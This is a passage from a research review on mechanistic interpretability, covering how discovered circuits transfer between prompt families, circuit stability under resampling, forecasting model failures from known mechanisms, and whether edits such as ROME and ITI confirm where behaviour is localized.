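The result for the third and eighth boxes is odder. On third-box questions, the native circuit scores 1.08 and the eighth-box circuit 0.96. The rule counts this as a failure, even though the eighth-box circuit is closer to the model's own score of 1. The rule can also count a transfer as successful when the transferred circuit is further from 1 than the native one. On first-box questions, the eighth-box circuit passes because its score of 1.22 is higher than the native circuit's 0.80.

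### Two tasks in one circuit

When circuits fail to transfer between families, a researcher might combine the families in one dataset. Rai and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by mixing prompts from two tasks. They first found a circuit on each task alone and confirmed that it did badly on the other. They then ran discovery on a dataset with half its prompts from each task and scored the resulting circuit on the two tasks separately.

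In Llama, with EAP-IG and 5% of the edges, the results for addition and entity binding were:

| Discovery dataset | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, so a researcher who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Discovery seems to have mostly combined the two circuits rather than found a more general mechanism that does both tasks. There was plenty of room for both circuits, because 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000.

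The same thing happened with all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks, whereas single-task circuits tested on the other task scored below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases. The mixture did not have to be even. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a dataset with only 30% IOI prompts was 88% as faithful on IOI as the single-task IOI circuit.

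EAP, the cruder method, produced two exceptions in nine pairs. For addition and entity binding in Llama, its mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only addition. In the other pair, the single-task circuits already worked moderately well on each other's prompts, so there was little to merge. Discovery can therefore merge circuits without this being visible in the faithfulness score, but it doesn't do so with every mixture.

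### Grouping the prompts before discovery

Standard discovery methods average each edge's score over the whole dataset, which hides whether different prompts depend on different edges. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first, then running a standard discovery method on each group.

The implementation first computes edge scores for each prompt separately and marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of that prompt's total score. It then compresses each prompt's long list of marks to 20 numbers and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar numbers. This gives one circuit per group, which the researcher can score on every prompt to see which prompts it explains.

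On mixtures of different tasks, the algorithm formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task, although it had no task labels. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the prompts into random groups, and the circuit found for each group was faithful to both tasks.

Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of families whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the algorithm mostly separated the two families. But the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of those pairs, and random groups also produced some division in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues also had to fix the number of groups in advance for these tests, because the automatic criterion divided the data too finely. A researcher who doesn't already know how many families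 a dataset contains would not know what number to set.

They present the groups as hypotheses, which seems right. The algorithm compares prompts by the edges that EAP-IG scores as important, so it can separate mechanisms only to the extent that those scores reflect them.

### When the circuit beats the model

IOI also shows that a circuit can fail on a new prompt family by performing better than its explanation predicts. In the usual account, the circuit follows a simple algorithm that discards any repeated name and outputs the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which that algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. In a harder version they also added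 "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary the most repeated name. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would then answer "John" instead of "Mary".

They tested GPT-2 small and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They calculated faithfulness as a simple ratio, as Wang and colleagues had.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
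| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of Mary greatly reduce the model's logit difference in favour of "Mary", but they hardly change the circuit's. With three mentions, the logit difference corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1 for the model and about 24 to 1 for the circuit.

The circuit's success is a by-product of ablation. In the full model, the second "Mary" is a repeated name just like the second "John", and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between them, which weakens the suppression of "John". But the published circuit includes the repetition-detecting heads only at the second "John", because standard IOI prompts have no other repeated name. Mean ablation removes the repetition signals from every other position, including the second "Mary". The S-inhibition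 head therefore attends mainly to "John" and steers the name movers towards "Mary" every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

Performing better than the model counts against the circuit here for the same reason as on prompts the model gets wrong. The circuit has to explain why GPT-2 small is less confident when Mary's name recurs, and the published circuit leaves out whatever causes this.

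Rai and colleagues' one-sided rule would probably miss this failure because it checks only for shortfalls, and the ratio here is 2.586. Measuring the distance from 1 in either direction, as the CMD does in the MIB benchmark, would catch it.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits use every head in the original one, and the edges overlap by 92% on prompts that mention Mary twice and 85% on prompts that mention her three times. The differences are extra edges from the added words. GPT-2 small therefore reuses the same heads on the new prompts, but the circuit as published, with its particular connections at particular positions, does not hold. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

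### What a failed transfer can mean

A circuit may fail to transfer because it was wrong or incomplete from the start, as the altered IOI prompts illustrate. In that case, discovery missed connections that its dataset never required. The circuit may also be right for its own family while the model uses a different mechanism on the new one, as Rai and colleagues suggest for names and letters. Or the model may do the same thing on both families, and the circuits differ because of how the discovery method responds to the data.

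In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the differences between circuits were artefacts. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then some filler, then the same five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They built five sets of prompts. Each of the first four used words from a single band of frequency in the model's training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. Using ACDC, they found three circuits for each set in each of five Pythia models (open research models, here with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), 75 in total.

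The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band had a slightly higher Jaccard index (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) than two from different bands. The difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. Overlap was low even within a band, averaging 0.385 in the largest model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found for only one band helped specifically on that band. They started from the edges common to all five sets, added the edges unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy improved by 0.756 on the edges' own band and 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges improved it by 0.010. So the edges mattered, but they helped with rare and common words almost equally. Across the five models, the improvement on other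 bands was 81–97% of the improvement on the edges' own band.

Only about 1% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three discovery runs for a band, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to every set. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and a full circuit.

They also ran a test that did not depend on any discovered circuit. They took the full model's activations at the last word of one prompt, inserted them into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the output changed to the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, the output changed to that answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band.

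A method that never finds distinct mechanisms would give the same results, so they built a control. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Before looking for circuits, they checked by ablation that these two routes were separate. In six models, removing a group of attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing a group of MLP layers did the reverse. In those six, overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same route and 0.211 between circuits for different routes, and edges specific to one route did not help with the other.

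Together, these experiments suggest how to separate the three readings:

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The circuit was incomplete | A circuit found on the new family contains the old one plus some missing connections, and explains both families |
| The model uses several mechanisms | Transfer fails both ways, it keeps failing when researchers repeat the discovery, and ablating different parts of the full model disrupts different families |
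| The difference is an artefact | The circuits differ in their edges but work on each other's prompts, and the differences change from one run to the next |

By this standard, the seven two-way failures that Rai and colleagues found are good candidates for separate mechanisms but not established cases. Their noise floor keeps the circuit fixed and resamples only the test prompts, so it doesn't include the variation from rerunning discovery. Their evidence from edges is weaker still. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for pairs that failed one way and 0.54 for pairs that didn't fail. Circuits found on two halves of the same family overlapped by 0.58, which means that much of the difference between circuits appears even within one family.

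Some of these differences could still be real despite the copying results. Changing word frequency is mild and leaves the copying rule untouched, whereas replacing names with letters could plausibly alter how a model tracks people. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, again varying only word frequency, and found similarly broad transfer. Their control used four-layer models with two deliberately separate routes. A pretrained model in which two mechanisms compete on the same prompt would be a harder test.

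They also found that some circuits transferred poorly. In the largest model, circuits found on common words got 71.7% of the rare-word prompts right, while circuits found on rare words got 92.1% of the common-word prompts right. They attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. On subject-verb agreement, where rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. Researchers can keep size from affecting the comparison by fixing it, as Rai and colleagues did.

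Two scoring choices can also make transfer look better than it is. First, many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that discovery rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five sets this way, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only the selected connections. Second, their circuits keep or remove an edge at all word positions at once, so they might not show when two families use the same edge at different positions. The published IOI circuit does specify positions, which is why the second "Mary" could expose a gap in it.

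### Circuits that change when the prompts are resampled

A transfer test compares circuits found by two searches, so we need to measure separately how much circuits vary between runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG using the bootstrap. They resampled a discovery dataset with replacement to make 100 new datasets of the same size, ran discovery on each and compared the resulting circuits. They did this for IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

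Circuits from two bootstrapped datasets had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for entirely new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than rewording them. This may be partly because a bootstrapped dataset repeats some prompts and omits others, so it typically contains only about 63% of the originals. The paraphrase average also excludes subject-verb agreement, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

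Some of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over a finite dataset leaves some of this noise in the scores, and once a cut-off is applied, small differences in score can determine whether an edge is included in the circuit.

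Many of the circuits also explained the model poorly. Those from bootstrapped datasets disagreed with the model's answer on 44% of prompts on average. In a separate comparison of settings, the IOI circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69–82% of prompts. A search that has not found a working circuit is unlikely to return the same edges twice, so the measured instability may overstate how unstable working circuits are.

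Instability is also different from non-identifiability, which means that several circuits fit the model's behaviour equally well. More prompts or better estimates can reduce instability, but no amount of data can decide between those circuits. Méloux and colleagues say the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets.

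### What a stability certificate guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves stability rather than measuring it. The method works with any discovery algorithm whose result does not depend on the order of the prompts. It makes many smaller datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p, runs the algorithm on each, and counts how often each component or edge ends up in the circuit. It certifies an edge as in if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and as out if more than that share exclude it. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

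The theorem states that certified decisions stay the same for any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt, and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose each run deletes 90% of the prompts on average and τ is 0.95. Then log(0.55) / log(0.9) is about 5.7, so the guarantee covers any five edits. The guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the method estimates the vote shares from a limited number of runs.

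Five edits are far fewer than a new prompt family would need, because moving from one of Rai and colleagues' families to another replaces all 600 discovery prompts. Even with τ close to 1, covering 600 edits would require a deletion rate so high that each run kept less than one prompt on average. The theorem therefore protects a circuit against a few odd or missing prompts, but not, in practice, against a change of wording, length or subject matter.

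A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful. A useless algorithm that returned the same edges for every dataset would win every vote and receive one. The method probably wouldn't separate merged mechanisms either, because random samples from an even mixture of two tasks usually contain both.

In practice, certified circuits did better than the theorem alone would suggest. On four sets of unusual or altered images, certified circuits for image classifiers were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for IOI and greater-than were at least as accurate as EAP-IG circuits and had up to 80% fewer edges. These results were measured on particular datasets, and the proof does not show that they hold on others.

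In the copying experiments on the largest Pythia model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs for a band, yet the circuits from one run were as accurate on another run's prompts as on prompts from their own run. This counts against Anani and colleagues' argument that a circuit must be stable to generalise, because one that changes with small edits to its dataset cannot be expected to work on different data.

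## Can a known mechanism predict where the model will fail?

A transfer test runs the circuit on new prompts and compares its output with the model's. In a forecast, the researcher uses her account of the mechanism to predict what the full model will do on a new input, then runs the model to check. The two approaches can suggest opposite results. When IOI prompts repeat both names, the published circuit does better than GPT-2 small, so someone who only ran the circuit would expect the model to have little trouble. The written account relies on only one name being repeated, which implies that these prompts should be hard for the model.

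Wang and colleagues made this prediction when they published the circuit. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% of standard ones. To check that the extra sentence was not confusing in itself, they replaced Mary's name in it with John's, and the error rate was 0.4%.

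Wang and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but their account does not explain its size. A model that could only discard repeated names would have no basis for choosing and would be wrong about half the time. They acknowledged that they did not fully understand how the model handles these prompts, and that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

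### Failures derived from reading a circuit

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) predicted less obvious failures from a circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections and the circuits were small enough to read. One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two.

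The circuit for this task first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and the model uses this average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. If the average is high enough, a second head makes the model output two closing brackets.

The model relies on an average, which is an unreliable substitute for a count, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict two failures. One was that unmatched opening brackets earlier in the file would raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two brackets. When they put such brackets in a code comment, the model made this mistake.

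The other failure comes from length. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The model should therefore close a very long nested list with only one bracket. The complete model did so, and its errors tracked the fall in the nesting signal. This supports the explanation, since a model might do worse on long inputs for many other reasons. Ordinary dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't limited to sparse models, although this doesn't show that the dense models contain the same circuit.

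A similar prediction worked in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Some attention heads help it count the characters in a line by attending to the previous line break. In other kinds of text, some of these heads attend to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that "@@" might also draw these heads' attention away from the line break in ordinary prose. They inserted it into a prompt without changing the length of the line, and this disrupted the model's line-break prediction.

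The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the model's top prediction, so inserting any odd pair of characters is not enough to change it. A few, mostly related to code or used as separators, disrupted the prediction much more. The size of the effect correlated with how far each sequence drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break. This comparison used only one prompt, but "@@" also misled the model when the researchers explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

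### Predicting a failure and explaining one

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a circuit to explain failures after they happened. They studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found a circuit with an average faithfulness score of 0.96. Many MLP neurons in the circuit follow simple rules. For example, one raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction falls in that range. The model reaches an answer by adding up many such contributions, a method Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics".

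To find out why this sometimes fails, they compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They first hypothesized that too few of the neurons' rules applied to the failed prompts, but on average more rules applied to those than to the correct ones. They then hypothesized that the relevant neurons contributed too little to the right answer. The total contribution was slightly higher on the correct prompts, and they concluded that this difference was the main reason for the failures.

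They may be right, but the evidence is weak. They already knew which prompts had failed, and they kept the second explanation they tried. That explanation also nearly restates the failure, because if these neurons produce the answer, the model will get a sum wrong when they support the right answer too little. A stronger test would be to set a cut-off for the total contribution using one set of sums, then predict which new sums the model will get wrong.

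Nikankin and colleagues predicted that ablating all the neurons that follow one rule would reduce accuracy most on the prompts to which that rule applies. On average it did, although much of the accuracy survived because the model uses several rules on each prompt. This supports their account of what the neurons do, but it doesn't predict where the intact model will fail.

A result supports an explanation to the extent that it would be less likely if the explanation were wrong. Suppose a researcher picks a prompt that has an 80% chance of causing a failure if her explanation is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. A failure then favours her explanation by 8 to 1. If she instead starts with the failures and looks for something that sets them apart, she will probably find it whether or not her explanation is right, so finding it is only weak evidence.

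Making the prediction in advance is not enough, however. Anyone might guess that very long lists are difficult, so a failure on one is weak evidence about the circuit unless it follows the nesting signal. The control sentence about John and the 180 inserted sequences help indicate how often the model would fail anyway. Researchers also need to report the predictions that turned out wrong, because picking the best two results out of ten brings back much of the freedom to choose after the fact that advance prediction removes.

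### Locating a variable

In each of these cases, researchers worked out a few failures by hand. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction more systematically, using knowledge of the mechanism to estimate how likely each of thousands of answers was to be correct. The method runs the model on each prompt first, so it predicts whether an answer is right rather than which kinds of prompt will lead to errors.

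The method starts with a high-level causal model, a short description of the steps needed to do the task. For IOI, the inputs are the two opening names and the name of the giver. An intermediate variable, the position, is "first" or "second" depending on which opening name is not repeated. The output is the name in that position. Huang and colleagues took such descriptions from earlier research.

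They then had to find where the language model represents the position. The basic tool is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's activations from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the base). It works like activation patching, except that researchers first use the causal model to predict the new output.

Suppose the base prompt opens with Mary and John, and John gives something away. The answer is the first name, "Mary". The source prompt opens with Tom and Alice, and Tom is the giver, so the answer is the second name, "Alice". If the researcher copies only the answer's position from the source run into the base run, the model should output the base prompt's second name, "John". If it outputs "Alice" instead, the researcher has copied the name rather than the position.

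A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace, meaning a small set of directions in the activations. The intervention is

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, and P keeps only the part that lies in the subspace. The intervention therefore replaces the base run's values in the subspace with the source's and keeps everything else. DAS leaves the language model unchanged and trains the subspace until the interventions produce the outputs that the causal model specifies. Huang and colleagues trained the subspace on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For IOI, they located the position at the second occurrence of the repeated name, in layers 9–12, using 256 directions.

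Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions that give the specified output. A high IIA shows that changing the subspace changes the answer in the expected way, but not whether the subspace can be used to predict mistakes.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues' main prediction method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable from a new prompt still works when they transplant it into prompts that the model handles correctly. For IOI it has four steps:

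1. Run the model on the test prompt and note its answer. If it gives the second opening name, the position should be "second".
2. Copy the activations in the position subspace into runs on several verified prompts, which are ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Use the causal model to work out the expected answer for each verified prompt. In this example, it is always the second opening name.
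4. Count how often the expected answer follows. If it does so in 18 of 20 runs, the score is 0.9.

The verified prompts have different names, places and objects, so a high score means that the transplanted position determines the answer in many settings. A low score suggests that the model answered the test prompt in some other way, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a sign of error. In another version of the method, the score is the average log probability of the expected answer's first tokens.

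They also allow the expected position to come from the test prompt instead of the model's answer. For IOI, that requires a rule that solves the task, and anyone with such a rule can check the answer directly. Using the model's answer avoids this problem but can miss some mistakes. If the model clearly represents the wrong position and answers accordingly, the transplant can work every time and the mistake will get a high score.

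Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier on the verified prompts to read the variable's value from its subspace. On a test prompt, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to its most likely value. For IOI, a result of 98% "second" suggests that the answer is correct, while 55% suggests that the model has not clearly determined the position.

### How well the predictions worked

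Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

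They used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- IOI
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price falls within a range
- RAVEL, which asks which country a city is in
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- UnlearnHP, in which the model has instructions not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter

For each task, they made two shifted settings by changing something that should not affect the solution, such as the language or wording. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. On IOI, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names and to 71% with a reworded prompt. They fitted every method only on ordinary prompts.

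The main baselines were the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own output, and an ordinary probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong, using activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how much the advantage varied across five of the ten shifted settings. The confidence column gives the best of four variants.

| Shifted setting | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
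|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was mainly under shift, and on ordinary prompts the probe did better on three of the five tasks, including PriceTag, where the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907.

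A further test on RAVEL shows the same pattern. Huang and colleagues began each prompt with two example cities from one country and varied the country. The model's accuracy was 89% with Vietnamese examples and 72% with Surinamese ones. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

The location of the variable was useful even without transplants. In six of the shifted settings, the causal variable was not at the last token, and in all six an ordinary probe did better at the variable's location than at the last token. With Chinese names in IOI, for example, its AUC-ROC rose from 0.607 to 0.806. But on reworded IOI prompts, a probe on activations outside the causal variable did better than the probe at the variable's location (0.749 against 0.665), so causal features were not always the better predictors.

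Value probing was less dependable, scoring only 0.611 on IOI with Chinese names and 0.603 on RAVEL even with ordinary prompts. Counterfactual simulation's score sometimes depended on how the researchers read the output. On PriceTag with a different currency, it scored 0.856 when they extracted the "yes" or "no" from the reply, but 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens.

### What the causal model leaves out

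The gains were smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. The causal model for MMLU describes how the language model selects one of the listed options, but not how it works out the law or algebra needed to choose correctly. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810.

Someone also has to propose the causal model. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes a method that seems to need less prior knowledge. It scores each answer by how large an intervention on the model's internals is needed to change it. Wrong answers changed under smaller interventions on average, but for Qwen2.5-7B on one question-answering dataset, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.62.

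These results also do not directly validate automated circuit discovery. Huang and colleagues tested variables they had located with DAS, using causal models proposed by people. They did not test whether edges selected by EAP-IG or a similar method could predict errors. Their results support the claim that a particular variable matters to the answer, but not a complete account of how the model computes that answer.

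A variable may strongly affect the model's answer but still be poor at predicting errors. IIA and AUC-ROC generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

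A representation of "yes" or "no" can control a model's verdict without containing any information about whether the verdict is right. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge whether their own programs were correct, then predicted whether each verdict was right. In gpt-oss-20b, interventions at some layers produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time. But when the programming language changed, value probes at those layers scored only 0.52–0.58, no better than probes on random subspaces of the same size.

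The other model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gave more encouraging results. When the programming language changed, an ordinary probe's average AUC-ROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while both of Huang and colleagues' causal methods fell only from about 0.76 to 0.73. Random subspaces scored 0.48–0.61 at the chosen layer, compared with 0.70–0.75 for the learned ones, so the small number of directions does not explain the advantage. Most of the advantage came from identifying programming problems on which the model's judgement was unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem, the causal methods were no better than an ordinary probe at telling the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. None of the methods transferred reliably between a set of competition puzzles and a set of practical programming tasks.

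*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version of the problem as a public competition. Entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in specified ways. In early tests on a balanced sample, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither baseline uses a known circuit, so a circuit-based method would have to beat 69% to show that knowing the mechanism helps.

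### Correct predictions from the wrong causal story

A correct forecast does not prove that the feature used to make it causes the behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The models could classify the training data perfectly by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that the parentheses were properly nested. The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which the training data did not contain.

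Li and colleagues looked at the models' attention on familiar strings. In some models, certain heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings, so the researchers could predict which rule a model would follow without running it on those strings.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removed these patterns. Models with one type of nesting-related head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with the other type became better. The second type was just as good a sign as the first that a model would follow the rule, even though its attention pattern was interfering with it.

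The same intervention had large effects on unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. A component may therefore have little effect on the discovery dataset but a large effect on the inputs where the predicted failure occurs. Researchers need to intervene on those inputs if they want to use a correct prediction as evidence for a circuit.

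## If an edit guided by a circuit works, does that confirm the circuit?

If a circuit shows which components produce a behaviour, researchers should be able to change that behaviour by editing those components. When such an edit works, they often count it as confirmation of the circuit. The argument has three steps:

1. According to the circuit, component X does Y.
2. Changing X changes Y.
3. Therefore, X is where the model computes Y.

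The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. X might supply something the model needs for every task, so changing it would disrupt Y along with much else. An edit to X might also override a result that the model computed somewhere else, which is plausible in a transformer because all components write to the same residual stream. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that a similar edit elsewhere would not have worked as well.

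### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made an influential version of this argument in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found that middle MLP layers were decisive when a model recalled a fact, and tested this by editing the weights of one such layer to change what the model recalled.

They located facts with causal tracing. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.462, the tracing effect is (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5, meaning that restoring those activations recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

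The editing method ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, ROME should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

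ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in those tests, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, a goal that closely copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

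Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing and editing test different things. Tracing may correctly show which activations carry a fact, even if an edit at another layer overrides that information. They hypothesized that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. If so, a successful edit at the traced layer doesn't further support the tracing result.

### Truthfulness in sixteen heads

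In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a case where the evidence from editing looked much stronger. They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

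To choose the heads, they trained a probe on each one to tell truthful answers from false ones, then took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each chosen head, ITI subtracts the average activation on false answers from the average on truthful answers, then adds a scaled copy of this difference to the head's output as the model writes each token. A model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful, so Wang and Veitch multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score.

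They compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and tried various strengths for each edit. Editing the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

But the comparison favoured the selected heads. The probes and the edits both used the difference between activations on truthful and false answers. Where a probe was inaccurate, ITI's estimate of which way to push that head was probably poor too. An edit to a random head might therefore have failed because it pushed in a poor direction, even if a better edit to the same head would have worked.

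Wang and Veitch dealt with this by training the best edit they could find at each location. Their edit changes a layer's output to the residual stream from r to

r′ = r + (a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. The edit adds the vector b to the heads' outputs, scaled on each token by the number a · o. Setting b to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to them. Wang and Veitch trained a and b to make truthful answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a limit.

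With these edits, training on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same training on all the heads. Many of the random sets also did about as well, including sets on which ITI had failed. The apparent advantage of the selected heads had come largely from the quality of the edits.

Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with single heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the same share held across the model, about 210 heads would work on their own.

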